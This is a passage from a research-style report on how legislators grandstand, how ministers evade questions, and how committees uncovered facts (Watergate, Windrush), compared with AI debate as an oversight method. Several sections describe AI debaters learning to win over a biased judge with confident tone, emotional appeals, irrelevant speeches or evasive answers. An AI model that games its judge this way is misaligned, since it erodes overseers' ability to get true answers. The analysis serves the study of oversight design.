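The students responded to payoffs that Park had chosen, so the experiment can't show how much legislators gain from performing. It may also understate the harm of grandstanding. Park's decision-maker always knows which witnesses are advocates and loses only the information that a neutral witness would have brought, but a voter watching a hearing might believe the advocates.

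### Measuring grandstanding in Congress

For *When Do Politicians Grandstand?* (2021), Park collected transcripts of 12,820 House hearings from 1997 to 2016, containing just over a million statements by committee members. Park developed a Grandstanding Score to rate each statement from 0 to 100.

To build the score, Park first took 3,000 paragraphs from the transcripts, showed them to online workers in pairs, and asked which paragraph in each pair was more like grandstanding. A statement counted as grandstanding if it praised or denounced someone, took a position on a policy, or asked a question meant to embarrass or attack a witness. Of the 387 people who took a training test, 169 passed and made 30,000 comparisons. A statistical model turned their choices into a score for each paragraph.

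Park then trained machine learning models on 2,700 of the paragraphs to predict the workers' grandstanding scores from the words. On the other 300 paragraphs, the correlation between the predicted and human scores was 0.70, so the models captured about half of the variation in the human scores. That is good enough to compare the averages of large groups of statements, but an individual statement's score may be well off.

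The definition causes a bigger problem for studying adversarial questioning. The score measures how much a member expresses opinions or attacks people, so a hostile question can score highly even if it gets a useful answer. In one practice question, workers compared two statements. In the first, a member calls a programme extraordinarily important and asks the witness why they proposed cutting it by nearly 40%. In the second, a member asks what can be done to make sure that the military health system has trained staff. The correct answer was that the first is more like grandstanding. It does contain more opinion, but the member is also asking the witness to justify a specific decision, which is the purpose of scrutiny.

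### Who grandstands

Park expected members to grandstand most when they had little power to make law, since speeches would then be their best way to please voters. The results mostly fit this prediction. When different parties controlled Congress and the presidency, the same person scored about 0.6 points higher for grandstanding in the minority than in the majority. The difference was about 1.3 points when the majority party also held the presidency. These differences are small compared with the 4.3 points or so by which a member's average score typically varied between two-year terms.

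Committees made a larger difference. Park compared members who sat on more than one committee in the same term:

- On the Appropriations, Budget, Rules, and Ways and Means committees, 564 members who weren't chairs averaged 47.9, against 45.4 on their other committees. These committees are powerful, but their chairs introduce most of the important bills.
- On committees that deal with foreign affairs and national security, 758 members averaged 46.6, against 44.6 elsewhere. The president has most of the power in these areas.

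The same people behaved differently on different committees, so grandstanding can't be just a matter of personality. Chairs, who have the most control over a committee's work, scored more than four points lower for grandstanding than other members in a comparison of individual statements.

Committees whose Democrats and Republicans were further apart ideologically had slightly lower grandstanding scores. This conflicts with the laboratory experiment, in which disagreement seemed to make members less interested in information. Park included the ideological gap only as a control, so this isn't a proper test, but the transcripts don't support a simple rule that more disagreement produces more grandstanding.

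A second set of transcripts suggests that performance and partisanship are partly separate. Rudra, Magleby and Sikdar (2025), in *C-QUERI*, trained a language model to guess a questioner's party from the question alone, using 16,130 House and Senate hearings. The model was right 59% of the time, against about 52% for always guessing the larger party. But its advantage was only about two percentage points on the House oversight committee, which has a reputation for party conflict. Rudra and colleagues suggest that members of both parties ask similarly aggressive questions there and differ mainly in whom they attack.

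These findings pose a problem for adversarial scrutiny, which relies on the opposition to expose the government's mistakes. Members of the minority have a motive to look for errors, but they also have more to gain from a speech, since they can do little with the information. In the experiment, minority members chose neutral witnesses when they had some hope of changing the decision, so that hope may determine whether an opposition investigates or only performs.

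### What performing earns

In the 2023 study, Park compared the scores with election results. When a member's average score in one term was a point higher than in their other terms, their vote share in the next election tended to be 0.07 percentage points higher. Most members' scores changed by no more than 4.3 points from one term to the next, which corresponds to about 0.3 percentage points of the vote, a difference that would matter only in a very close race. A ten-point rise, which is unusual, corresponds to 0.7 percentage points.

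Members who were better at getting bills through Congress didn't win more votes, but they received more money from political action committees, which raise and donate campaign funds. Moving from the lowest to the highest legislative effectiveness score was associated with about $592,000 more in donations per term. Grandstanding made no measurable difference to these donations. Park worries that members could win over voters with speeches while writing laws for donors.

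Park describes these results as correlational. Something else may have changed at the same time as a member's speaking style, such as the strength of their local campaign. To check whether electoral success leads to grandstanding, Park compared each term's grandstanding score with the member's vote share at the previous election and found no relationship. But the results were mixed when Park allowed each member's vote share to follow its own trend over time.

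The link with votes also depended on how many members spoke at the hearing, which Park uses as a sign of public attention. It was positive when many spoke and negative when few did. If the link is causal, performing wins votes only at hearings that attract public attention.

### Who gets invited, and to discuss what

Members also shape a hearing by choosing its witnesses. *How Are Politicians Informed?*, by Ban, Park and You, covers 74,082 congressional hearings between 1960 and 2018, with 755,540 witnesses. The committee chair has the final say over most invitations. Since 1970, the minority has had the right to call its own witnesses on at least one day of each hearing.

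Ban and colleagues first looked at which witnesses offered the most analysis. In House transcripts from 1997 to 2016, government officials and researchers used the highest proportion of words connected with evidence and reasoning, and individual citizens and religious groups used the lowest. The difference was modest. In testimony of average length, about 1,900 words, an official would use roughly 32 more of these words than a citizen.

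Ban and colleagues also found that, for hearings about legislation, House committees invited a larger share of these more analytical witnesses, officials and researchers, when they were exploring a subject and had no bill in front of them. Once there was a bill, committees turned more to trade unions, trade associations and membership groups. They argue that a chair is free to learn before taking a public position, but once there is a bill, the chair needs to know who will support it and has to build a case.

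Party control of the presidency mattered too. When the president came from the other party, the share of officials among witnesses fell by 2.6 percentage points, or about 7.5% of the average, and the share of researchers rose by about two points. The drop in officials came on subjects the president had emphasised in State of the Union speeches. Committees seem to replace some of the missing expertise, but officials often know things about a programme that nobody outside the government knows.

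Committees also need help to find neutral experts. In 1995 the new Republican majority in the House closed the Office of Technology Assessment, which had advised Congress on science and technology. Two House committees had relied on it heavily. The share of researchers among their witnesses then fell by at least 24% relative to other committees, although they might have been expected to invite more outside scientists. Ban and colleagues think these committees had lost the people who knew which scientists to ask. The House also cut committee staff that year, which may have made the problem worse.

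These records classify witnesses by employer, so they can't show whether a chair invited a university researcher for their expertise or because they already agreed with the chair. *How Congress Gathers Information* (Ban, Park and You, 2025), a summary of their book on the subject, says that legislators choose witnesses who suit their political goals. The counts of officials and researchers probably miss much of this selection.

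Grandstanding also varies with a hearing's purpose and topic. Lewallen, Park and Theriault applied the Grandstanding Score to hearings from 1997 to 2016 and sorted them by purpose. Hearings about a new problem scored about 0.65 points higher than those about a proposed solution, and about 1.4 points higher than those on how an existing policy was working. By topic, scores were relatively high for the economy, social welfare, education and civil rights, and lowest for science and technology.

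Hearings on technology can be heated. In January 2024, senators summoned the heads of several social media companies to a hearing on the exploitation of children. Lindsey Graham told Mark Zuckerberg of Meta that he had blood on his hands, and two other senators questioned the head of TikTok about his citizenship. Lewallen and colleagues point out that the hearing was about a problem rather than a specific bill, although some senators promoted particular bills. They also note that reporters concentrated on the dramatic moments, which rewards members for creating them.

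A narrow question may leave less room for performance. Rudra and colleagues found something similar in hearings on authorising government programmes, which tend to be technical. Their model distinguished the parties with 51.9% accuracy, barely above the 51.8% from always guessing the larger party. AI debate has an advantage here because both debaters start from one specific question, which the judge knows.

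### Does publicity make it worse?

If legislators perform for an audience, they should perform more when the audience is larger. This is hard to test fairly because hearings that attract attention differ from other hearings in many ways. The best test would be to choose at random which legislators get publicity, and researchers have done this in Vietnam.

Vietnam is a single-party state, but delegates to its National Assembly can question ministers directly in sessions held twice a year. *The Adverse Effects of Sunshine* (Malesky, Schuler and Tran, 2012) reports a 2010 experiment in which the researchers worked with VietnamNet, a leading online newspaper, to give 144 randomly chosen delegates their own web pages. Every day during the session, the newspaper posted these delegates' speeches and questions. It also published a scorecard of how many questions they asked and how many criticized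 the government. The researchers compared these delegates with 318 others who had no page.

On average, the pages made no difference to how many questions delegates asked or how critical they were. But in places where more people subscribed to the internet, the delegates with pages became more cautious. At the level of internet use in Vietnam's two biggest cities, they asked significantly fewer questions than the other delegates and cut their direct criticism of ministers by more than 12%. They were also 10% less likely to return to the assembly after the 2011 election. The party didn't renominate some of them and placed others in districts that were harder to win. The researchers found no sign that voters had reacted to the pages.

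Malesky and colleagues explain this by the role of the assembly. Party leaders can tolerate criticism in a fairly private setting, where they learn from it about problems in the provinces, but it threatens them when the public can easily read it. Malesky and colleagues cite a model by Andrea Prat (2005) in which people who know more than their audience may do the conventional thing when the audience can see their actions, even if something else would work better.

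In *Sunshine works*, the World Bank's James Anderson (2013) disagreed with this reading. He calculated that for more than 80% of delegates, the same figures predict a positive effect of publicity, though one too small to distinguish from zero. He also pointed out that the two groups of delegates had differed before the experiment, and that delegates from places with more internet access tended to be more critical. The evidence for a chilling effect comes from a few places with high internet access, and Malesky and colleagues call that part of their findings more speculative. It is safer to conclude that publicity didn't improve questioning in this assembly, and may have discouraged it where the audience was largest.

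A later trial in the same assembly gave delegates information about citizens' views instead of publicity. According to the AEA RCT Registry, a public register of economics experiments, these delegates prepared more for debates and were more likely to speak in 2018. Evidence on whether the information changed what they said was mixed. Knowing what the public wanted seems to have encouraged delegates, which publicity had not done.

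### Publicity in democratic parliaments

In a democracy, a politician who attacks a minister in public is more likely to gain from it than to lose their seat, so an audience should make members more dramatic rather than silence them. Osnabrügge, Hobolt and Rodon (2021), in *Playing to the Gallery*, looked for this effect in about two million speeches from the UK House of Commons and the Irish parliament. They measured emotive language with a dictionary of emotionally loaded words, adapted to the way politicians speak.

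Members used more emotive language in debates with a large public audience, such as Prime Minister's Questions and the first day of debate on the Queen's Speech, which sets out the government's plans. This held even when the researchers compared the same speaker on the same topic. They found a similar pattern in Ireland.

*MPs use emotive rhetoric to sway voters in high-profile debates*, by Hobolt, Osnabrügge and Rodon, gives an example. Keir Starmer asked Boris Johnson whether the British people deserved a prime minister they could trust instead of a government full of sleaze and scandal. Johnson replied that Labour changed its position with the wind. Listeners can't check either remark. But when Starmer asked about the Downing Street party, he named a date and an event.

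However, an emotive question can still seek information. An MP can describe a patient's death in emotional terms and still ask a precise question about hospital staffing. Prime Minister's Questions also differs from other debates by setting party leaders against each other in short exchanges. Some of the extra emotion may come from that confrontation rather than from having an audience.

There is less evidence on closed sessions. The House Intelligence Committee had a low Grandstanding Score for a committee that deals with national security, and it holds most of its major hearings behind closed doors. But Park had transcripts only of its public hearings, so the score doesn't directly measure how members behave in private. Malesky and colleagues cite research on lobbying in the European Union, where negotiators became more cautious when they feared their discussions would become public. The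 Congressional Research Service similarly suggests that witnesses may be more candid in private. None of these studies compares the same committee with and without cameras, which would be the most direct test.

### The case for publicity

Closed sessions also protect people who have something to hide. Malesky and colleagues describe two ways openness can improve politicians' conduct in democracies: some politicians behave better because they know voters are watching, and voters can replace those who don't. In a pilot study in Uganda, researchers published scorecards on randomly chosen members of parliament, who became 50% more likely to take part in later sessions. In other experiments, voters who were told about candidates' criminal records or corruption in office used the information to punish and reward the right politicians.

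Both mechanisms require an audience with the power to remove someone. This may explain why the Vietnamese pages had no such benefit, since the party decided who could stand for election. Secrecy also weakens legislative scrutiny in democracies if voters are the judge, because a minister who refuses to answer in a closed room loses no support among them.

The effect of publicity depends on what the public sees. The studies that favour publicity mostly gave people records of what politicians had done, such as their attendance or their crimes. Grandstanding is a risk when the audience sees the questioning itself and rewards members for how they sound. Many countries' information laws make a similar distinction by letting citizens see the advice behind a decision only after the government has carried it out, so that advisers can speak frankly beforehand. A legislature could in principle question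 witnesses in private and publish the transcript later. Members would still know that voters might read it, but they would have less reason to aim for a clip on the evening news.

### Debaters who learn what persuades

Training rewards AI debaters for winning over a judge rather than voters. If judges prefer a confident tone or emotional appeals, debaters will learn to use them, just as legislators learn what gets them on television.

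The incentive to perform could be much stronger for AI debaters than for legislators. A member of the House faces voters every two years, and a large change in speaking style is associated with a difference of less than one percentage point in vote share. An AI debater is rewarded after every debate, based only on the judge's verdict. A weakness in the judge that would hardly matter in one hearing could therefore shape the debater's behaviour over thousands of debates.

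In Park's model, members earn points separately from accuracy and from advocates, so they can trade one for the other. An AI debater earns points only by winning, so it has a reason to be accurate only if accurate arguments persuade the judge. If the judge has already decided, like Park's fully biased decision-maker, evidence doesn't change the verdict, and training doesn't reward debaters for providing it. Judge bias is therefore a central problem for debate.

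AI debate does have a safeguard that most hearings lack. When Norman changed the subject from Hurricane Ida to the border, nobody else in the room stood to gain by pointing it out to a judge. In a debate, the reward is zero-sum, so an opponent would gain by telling the judge that the speech had nothing to do with the question. But this only helps if the judge accepts the objection. If the judge likes the speech anyway, both debaters will learn to give irrelevant speeches.

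## How do witnesses and ministers evade questions, and who notices?

A member who asks a real question may still not get an answer. In October 2015 Jeremy Corbyn, the new Leader of the Opposition, asked David Cameron to guarantee that cuts to tax credits, a benefit for people in low-paid work, would leave nobody worse off the following year. Cameron replied that what he could guarantee was his commitment to an economy with high pay, low taxes and lower welfare. He kept to Corbyn's subject and reused the word "guarantee", but did not answer yes or no.

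### How researchers code an answer

Bull and Waddle (2019), in *Let me now answer, very directly, Marie's question*, counted this as a non-reply. They used a method that Peter Bull, a psychologist, had developed for television interviews. The coder first works out what sort of answer the question calls for. Some questions need a yes or a no, some need a choice between stated options, and those beginning with words like "what" or "when" need a particular piece of information. The coder then puts the response into one of three groups:

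- An explicit reply gives the information requested.
- An intermediate reply gives only part of it, or only implies it. Cameron's answer would probably have gone here if he had said that most families would gain.
- A non-reply doesn't give it at all.

The reply rate counts only explicit replies, so a rate of 20% doesn't mean the other 80% of answers were empty. When two people independently coded the same two interviews, their agreement was 0.82 on the kappa scale, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance.

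Bull and Waddle prefer the term "non-reply" to "evasion" because a politician may have good reason not to answer. In November 2015, for example, Corbyn asked Cameron whether National Health Service waiting lists or deficits were rising faster. Either answer would have conceded that both were rising. Cameron talked about the number of operations instead, and the coders recorded a non-reply.

Other questions are easy to answer. Corbyn once read out an email from a woman called Rosie, who worked hard but still lived with her parents, and asked what Cameron would do to help people facing high house prices and rents. Cameron listed his housing policies, as any prime minister could, and this counted as an explicit reply. A reply rate therefore depends on the questions as much as on the person answering them.

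### The main types of evasion

In an article for the London School of Economics, Bull says that he and his colleagues have identified 37 ways of not replying. He also gives the share of Theresa May's evasive answers to Corbyn that used each of the most common ways. The shares add up to more than 100% because one answer can combine several. The examples below come from the official records of the UK and Canadian parliaments.

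| Type of evasion | Share of May's evasive answers | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Making a political point | 92% | Asked about health service waiting lists and deficits, Cameron predicted a winter crisis for the Labour Party. |
| Ignoring the question | 43% | Asked whether she had discussed Boris Johnson's past remarks about black people with him before making him Foreign Secretary, May talked about police searches. |
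| Answering a modified question | 26% | Asked to guarantee that nobody would be worse off, Cameron guaranteed his commitment to an economic vision. |
| Attacking the questioner | 23% | During questions on the health service, Cameron imagined his mother telling Corbyn to put on a proper suit. |
| Implying that the answer has already been given | 19% | Asked why the finance minister didn't resign after paying a friend $200,000 for a speech, a Canadian minister said the MP hadn't bothered to read the published documents. |
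| Acknowledging the question without answering it | 16% | Asked whether cuts to universal credit, a welfare benefit, would leave millions worse off, May referred to Corbyn's point and then explained why the benefit was a good reform. |

Bull describes four of these evasions as covert: ignoring the question, modifying it, acknowledging it without answering, and claiming to have answered it already. They hide the fact that the minister hasn't answered, which an open refusal would reveal. The sceptical judge in Milgrom and Roberts's model treats silence as bad news for the speaker, but a judge can do this only after noticing the evasion.

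### How often politicians reply

Bull and Strawson (2020), in *Can't answer?*, studied all 23 sessions of Prime Minister's Questions in May's first term, from July 2016 to April 2017. She replied explicitly to 11% of Corbyn's questions, or about 15 of 138, assuming six questions a session.

| Who was answering | Setting | Reply rate |
|---|---|---|
| UK party leaders, 1987–1992 | 33 broadcast interviews | 46% |
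| UK party leaders, 2015 and 2017 elections | 26 broadcast interviews | 38% |
| Theresa May, 2016 and 2017 | Six broadcast interviews | 27% |
| David Cameron, 2015–2016 | Corbyn's questions at Prime Minister's Questions | 23% for questions from the public, 20% for the rest |
| Australian ministers | 48 opposition questions at question time | 17% |
| Theresa May, 2016–2017 | Corbyn's questions at Prime Minister's Questions | 11% |

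People who aren't politicians answer questions explicitly much more often than politicians do. *SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Thomas, Filandrianos and colleagues, 2026) cites research by Bull in which non-politicians gave explicit replies to 70% to 89% of questions in television interviews.

Bull and Waddle suggest three possible causes of the low answer rates in parliament: prime ministers may be warier when an opponent is asking, opponents may ask more unanswerable questions than journalists do, or politicians in general may have become more evasive since the 1980s. Within about a year, May answered 27% of questions from interviewers and 11% from Corbyn, so neither her personality nor a long-term trend can easily explain the gap. The setting or the questions probably explain it, although the interviewer figure comes from only six interviews.

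The interviewer's advantage may come from being able to return to the same point immediately. The Leader of the Opposition can do that too, but has only six questions and often wants to use them to attack the government on several issues. None of these studies separates the effect of the format from the effect of hostile questions.

### Corbyn's questions from the public

Corbyn tried to change the questions by emailing thousands of people before his first session as leader to ask what they wanted to put to the prime minister. He received 40,000 replies. He began with a question about expensive housing from a woman called Marie, which Cameron promised to answer "very directly".

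Bull and Waddle studied Corbyn's first 20 sessions against Cameron, which contained 31 questions from the public and 89 others. They expected Cameron to reply more often to the public's questions, as politicians do in broadcast programmes. He gave explicit replies to 23% of the public's questions and 20% of the others, a difference that could be due to chance.

Cameron did make personal attacks less often when answering questions from the public. He attacked Corbyn in 19.4% of those answers, compared with 28.1% of his answers to other questions. Bull and Waddle think a prime minister may not want to look disrespectful when responding to an ordinary person's concerns.

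The evidence for this effect is weaker than the percentages make it look. Cameron made six attacks in 31 answers, and at his usual rate he would have made about nine. In the statistical tests, he was significantly more insulting than Corbyn on ordinary questions but not on the public's. The tests didn't directly compare Cameron's own rates, and a difference of three attacks could easily be chance. Corbyn also asked many of the public's questions in his first few sessions, when both men may have been more polite anyway.

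If the effect is real, it shows that a minister can answer more politely without answering more fully. Changing who appeared to be asking may have made Cameron more civil, but Corbyn complained in 2016 that Cameron was still failing to give proper answers.

### Relevant answers that don't reply

*Measuring the Quality of Answers in Political Q&As with Large Language Models* (Alvarez and Morrier, 2025) seems at first to contradict these figures. It found that answers in the Canadian parliament's daily Question Period were generally at least moderately relevant to the question, and far more relevant than random replies would be. Only some were weakly connected to the question.

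Alvarez and Morrier studied 58,343 exchanges between 2006 and 2021, far too many to code by hand. They measured how easily a computer could match an answer to the question that prompted it. A language model turns each question and each answer into a long list of numbers that represents its meaning. They trained the model on 5% of the exchanges, adjusting it so that the numbers for a question were close to those for its real answer and far from those for other answers. They then scored nearly all the remaining exchanges by how close the numbers for the question and answer were. A score near 1 means the question and answer are very close in meaning, and a score near 0 means they are unrelated.

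Answers that could have followed almost any question scored lowest. One MP asked how Canadians could trust the prime minister to deal with China, and the reply was to congratulate four people who had just won by-elections. Another asked the Speaker for a search warrant to find a missing climate bill, and a minister joked about hearing the MP through mediums. Questions about ethics, corruption, expenses and broken promises got some of the least relevant answers under both Conservative and Liberal governments.

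An answer can score highly on this measure because it is relevant, even if it adds little information. Four of the five highest-scoring answers were to friendly questions that invited a minister to describe the government's work. In one exchange, a government MP said that injured veterans could receive between $4,000 and $6,000 a month and asked for an update on their benefits. The answer repeated those figures, added very little else, and scored 0.95.

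Alvarez and Morrier acknowledge this, calling relevance necessary but not sufficient for a good answer and noting that merely restating the question can earn a high score. They chose relevance partly because a minister can legitimately dispute a question's premises. One of their top five answers did that. An opposition MP challenged a minister's figures on smuggled guns, and the minister, a former Toronto police chief, explained where the figures had come from.

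An answer can score well for relevance without replying to the question, or reply to it and score badly. Cameron's answer on tax credits was about pay, tax and welfare, so it would probably have scored well for relevance, but it was a non-reply. A bare "no" would have been an explicit reply, but it would be hard for a computer to match to the right question, because "no" could answer thousands of questions. Most answers in a parliament could therefore be relevant even if few give the information requested. The UK and Canadian studies measure different things, so they can't show which parliament is more evasive.

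The relevance of answers also varied with who asked. Answers to government MPs were far more relevant than answers to the opposition. Among opposition parties, those closer to the government's views got more relevant answers, and smaller parties usually did better than the official opposition. The official opposition, which has the most to gain from exposing the government, seems to get the least relevant answers. Its own questions may be part of the reason, since Alvarez and Morrier point out that members can word questions to embarrass a minister rather than to learn anything.

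### When listeners notice a dodge

Evasion is less useful when the audience notices it. *The Artful Dodger* (Rogers and Norton, 2011) reports four experiments on when people notice evasion.

In the first, 333 people watched a four-minute clip of a mock political debate online. The second speaker always gave the same answer, about universal health care. The moderator had asked him about health care in one version and about illegal drug use in the other, where his answer dodged the question. Afterwards, viewers chose which of four subjects he had been asked about: education, health care, the drug problem or the war on terror.

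When the speaker answered the question he was asked, 85% of viewers remembered it correctly. When he dodged it, only 45% did, and 40% thought he had been asked about health care, the subject of his answer. The answer had apparently replaced the question in their memory. The two subjects were easy to tell apart, since 94% of another group, who read the answer at their own pace, matched it to health care.

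Rogers and Norton had also told some viewers only to pay attention, others to think about whether they liked the speakers, and others to check whether the speakers answered the questions.

| What viewers were told to do | Remembered the question after a dodge |
|---|---|
| Pay attention | 39% |
| Judge whether they liked the speakers | 25% |
| Check whether the speakers answered | 69% |

Viewers who were judging likeability did no better than the 25% expected from guessing at random among four options. The gap between them and viewers with no special instructions could be due to chance. Rogers and Norton take this as a sign that people judge speakers socially unless directed otherwise. Telling people to check made a large difference, but almost a third of them still got the question wrong.

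The second experiment, with 243 people listening to a recording, added a cruder dodge, in which the speaker gave his health care answer to a question about the war on terror. After this dodge, 70% of listeners remembered the question, compared with 54% when he was asked about drugs and 82% when he answered properly. Listeners also rated him on trust, likeability, honesty and ability, using a scale from 1 to 6. His average rating was 3.46 for the proper answer and 2.75 for the crude dodge. For the subtler dodge, on the drugs question, it was 3.28, which wasn't significantly lower than for the proper answer.

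In the third experiment, 275 people saw the speaker answer the health care question fluently, dodge the drugs question fluently, or give the same health care answer with pauses and "um"s added. Viewers rated the hesitant answer lowest, at 2.78 on average, against 3.24 for the dodge and 3.31 for the fluent answer to the health care question. A minister therefore has good reason to rehearse a smooth answer to a related question instead of struggling with the one asked.

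The last experiment tested a remedy on 288 people. For half of them, the text of the question stayed on the screen while the speaker talked. After a dodge, 88% of these viewers remembered the question, compared with 39% of those who couldn't see it. The 88% was close to the 95% recorded when the speaker answered properly, also with the text on screen. Rogers and Norton warn that a vague caption, such as "the economy", might help a dodger by making an answer to a similar question look acceptable.

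These experiments all used the same mock debate and essentially the same answer. They measured whether people remembered the question, which isn't quite the same as noticing that the speaker avoided it. Outside an experiment, nobody offers listeners four options to choose from, so Rogers and Norton think real detection rates are probably lower.

Their speaker also changed the subject, whereas many ministers don't. Keeping Corbyn's question on the screen would have reminded viewers that it was about tax credits, but they would still have had to work out that Cameron's guarantee was different from the one Corbyn asked for. Displaying the question should therefore work best against answers that change the subject, and less well against those that stay on the subject without answering the question.

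### When an opponent points it out

The viewers in these experiments had no opponent to tell them about the dodge. In a legislature or an AI debate they would have one, but that opponent can gain from accusing a speaker of dodging even when it isn't true.

David Clementson, who studies political communication, examined accusations of dodging in US presidential debates from 1996 to 2012. According to Scientific American, the accused candidate had gone off topic only a third of the time and had mentioned the topic of the question in every case. Clementson concluded that most of the accusations were unfair, but he was testing for relevance, and Cameron would have passed that test on tax credits. Clementson might have found more of the accusations justified if he had asked, as Bull does, whether candidates gave the requested information.

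Listeners' loyalties can also keep them from noticing evasion. The Psychologist reports an experiment by Clementson in which people who noticed a dodge trusted the politician less. His further analysis suggested that trust and noticing affect each other, so people may also be slower to notice dodges by politicians they already trust.

Pressing hard for an answer can also backfire. Grady College's *5 ways politicians benefit from really hostile media interviews* describes an experiment with a liberal Democrat interviewed on Fox News, a conservative channel. Viewers who thought the interviewer was more hostile trusted the politician more, regardless of their own party. An opponent who correctly identifies an evasion may therefore lose the audience's support by sounding too aggressive.

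### Can language models detect evasion?

A judge who has no party and always has the question to hand might do better. Thomas and colleagues organised a competition in 2026, called CLARITY, to see how well software could recognise evasive answers. It was part of SemEval, a regular series of contests for language software. The material came from White House interviews with four presidents, from George W. Bush to Joe Biden. People had sorted each answer into one of three groups:

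- A clear reply gives the requested information in the form requested.
- An ambivalent reply can be understood in more than one way. This group includes answers that are implicit, too general or partial, as well as those that dodge the question or deflect to another point.
- A clear non-reply openly declines to answer, claims not to know or asks for clarification.

The software had to predict each answer's group and, in a second task, its exact type. The scores, called macro-F1, run from 0 to 1. They are higher when the software finds more of the answers that belong in a group and wrongly includes fewer others, and rare groups count as much as common ones.

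On the three groups, the best of 41 teams scored 0.89, well above the 0.68 of the organisers' best existing system. The median was 0.72, according to *CSE-UOI at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026), which describes the third-placed system. The winning team first had a language model identify the exact type of evasion, then worked out the group from that. Identifying the exact type was harder, and the best score was 0.68, no better than the existing system's.

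The scoring was generous, because two people labelled each answer in the final test and software got credit for agreeing with either. In the original data, annotators agreed almost perfectly (0.97) when telling clear replies from clear non-replies, but less often (0.71) when telling clear replies from ambivalent ones. *Duluth at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (2026) reports that its system, which came eighth, had the most trouble with that same distinction.

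For a judge, some mistakes matter more than others. *AsymVerify at SemEval-2026 Task 6* (Kawada, 2026) describes a system that came second using OpenAI's GPT-5.2, but its breakdown of errors comes from development tests with another model, GLM-4.7. In those tests, the system accepted 99 answers as clear replies, and people had labelled 42 of those ambivalent. When it reported that a president had answered the question, it was therefore wrong more than 40% of the time. It very rarely confused a clear reply with an open refusal.

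Instructions seem to matter for models as they did for Rogers and Norton's viewers. Kawada told the model to be sceptical of answers that sound substantial but avoid the question, and had it recheck any answer it had labelled with low confidence. With GLM-4.7, rechecking raised the score from 0.56 to 0.73. The share of all answers labelled correctly fell slightly, from 77.6% to 75.3%, so the improvement was in the rarer groups.

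Prahallad, Choudarypally and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt-Based Clarity Evaluation and Topic Detection in Political Question Answering*, gave GPT-5.2 simpler instructions. It put 59% of answers in the right group, and 64% when they showed it examples and asked it to reason step by step. Kawada's final score with the same model was 0.85, but the answers and scoring method were different, so better instructions may explain only part of the gap.

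The difficulty also arises in Romanian. *PolERo* (Ștefan and Nisioi, 2026) applied the same labels to 3,574 answers by five Romanian presidents. When a journalist asked whether forests were a matter of national security, one president replied that they were a matter of national spirit. Three people labelled each answer in the test set, and they agreed least about deflections like this one. GPT-5.4 scored 0.76 on the three groups in both languages. Stronger models have come out since, but they can't remove disagreements between the people whose labels they have to match.

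The software was given both the question and the answer, so forgetting the question can't explain these errors. Like a viewer with the question on screen, it still had to determine whether a relevant answer gave the information requested. A judge in an AI debate would also have to decide whether that information was true, which none of these tests measured.

Moreover, the presidents were trying to satisfy journalists and voters, and did not know that software would later grade their answers. AI debaters train against the judge itself, so a judge that scored 0.89 on the presidents' answers could do considerably worse on the debaters' answers.

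## What has legislative questioning uncovered, and what effect has it had?

Committees have sometimes brought out facts that a government or public body wanted to keep private, and in a few cases the records are good enough to work out how. In the Watergate, Amber Rudd and Post Office cases, a public question was never enough by itself. Two large studies of the US Congress give some idea of whether agencies behave better after a hearing.

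### The Watergate tapes

In June 1972 police arrested burglars in the Democratic Party's offices in the Watergate building in Washington. A Senate committee chaired by Sam Ervin, a Democrat, investigated the burglary and the attempts to cover it up. In June 1973 John Dean, who had recently lost his job as White House counsel, told the committee that President Richard Nixon had taken part in the cover-up. Nixon denied it, and CBS News' *Today In History* describes the case as one man's word against another's.

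The committee's staff looked for someone who could settle the matter. Dean, Armstrong and Butterfield (2012) recall in *President Nixon's Secret Tapes* that Scott Armstrong, an investigator for the Democratic majority, drew a chart on a restaurant's paper tablecloth, showing everyone in regular contact with Nixon or Dean. One of them was Alexander Butterfield, who had controlled the papers going in and out of the president's office.

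Armstrong also had a detailed account of Nixon's meetings with Dean, which a White House lawyer had given to the committee's chief Republican lawyer, Fred Thompson, to help Republicans question Dean. It closely matched Dean's testimony, except that it shifted the blame to Dean. When a colleague told him about the document, Armstrong wondered how the White House could have reconstructed the meetings so precisely.

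Three staff members interviewed Butterfield in private on 13 July 1973. Armstrong asked about office routine for about three hours, including who took notes and what each drawer contained, and then showed him the account. Butterfield said that it was too detailed to have come from Nixon's dictated recollections, and that only Dean could have taken notes. He put it down and said he would think about it.

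Donald Sanders, a Republican staff lawyer and former FBI agent, then asked whether there was any truth to the talk of a tape recording in the Oval Office. Gene Boyce, the Democratic lawyer in the room, recalls the question this way in an article for Best Lawyers. Dean had told the staff that Nixon's leading questions made him feel he was being taped. Boyce and Sanders had also noticed that someone had gone back through 18 months of Nixon's desk calendar and filled in the subject of many of the meetings, which suggested that a fuller record existed. Butterfield answered by describing the whole taping system.

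The staff's notes, which survive as the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's *Interview with Alexander P. Butterfield* (1973), show how much the disclosure of the tapes depended on someone asking. Butterfield had already volunteered information to prosecutors about a $350,000 cash fund, but he hadn't told the special prosecutors about the tapes because none of their questions related to them. He said he knew Nixon didn't want anyone to reveal the system, "but you asked me". He also underestimated how much he was revealing. According to Time's *The Battle for Nixon's Tapes*, he assumed that two of Nixon's other aides had already been asked the same question.

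The accounts differ on some details. Boyce and Armstrong spoke about four decades later, and each stresses his own preparation. Boyce says that the stenographer shredded her shorthand notes by mistake, but the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library's archive guide, *Deputy Assistant to President Nixon; Secretary to the Cabinet*, lists them among its holdings. Butterfield also wrote corrections all over a copy of the staff's summary. None of this changes the main point, that Butterfield disclosed the system in private, in answer to a direct question.

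The committee already knew what Butterfield would say when he repeated his account on television three days later, but the public hearing made the disclosure hard to ignore. The White House confirmed it by letter the same day and, as Time reported, dated the system to the spring of 1971, about a year later than Butterfield had thought. Nobody yet knew whom the tapes would help. A spectator writing in American Heritage remembers leaving the room convinced that they would disprove Dean's story.

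Nixon refused to give the committee the tapes. He surrendered recordings to the special prosecutor only after the Supreme Court ordered him to in July 1974, and he resigned that August.

### Amber Rudd and the removal targets

On 25 April 2018 the Commons Home Affairs Committee took evidence on the Windrush scandal, in which the Home Office had treated long-settled residents, many from Caribbean families, as illegal immigrants. Lucy Moreton, who led a union for immigration staff, told MPs that enforcement teams had targets for removing people from the country. Later in the same session, Yvette Cooper, the committee's chair, asked Amber Rudd, the Home Secretary, about the targets. Rudd replied that the department didn't have targets for removals.

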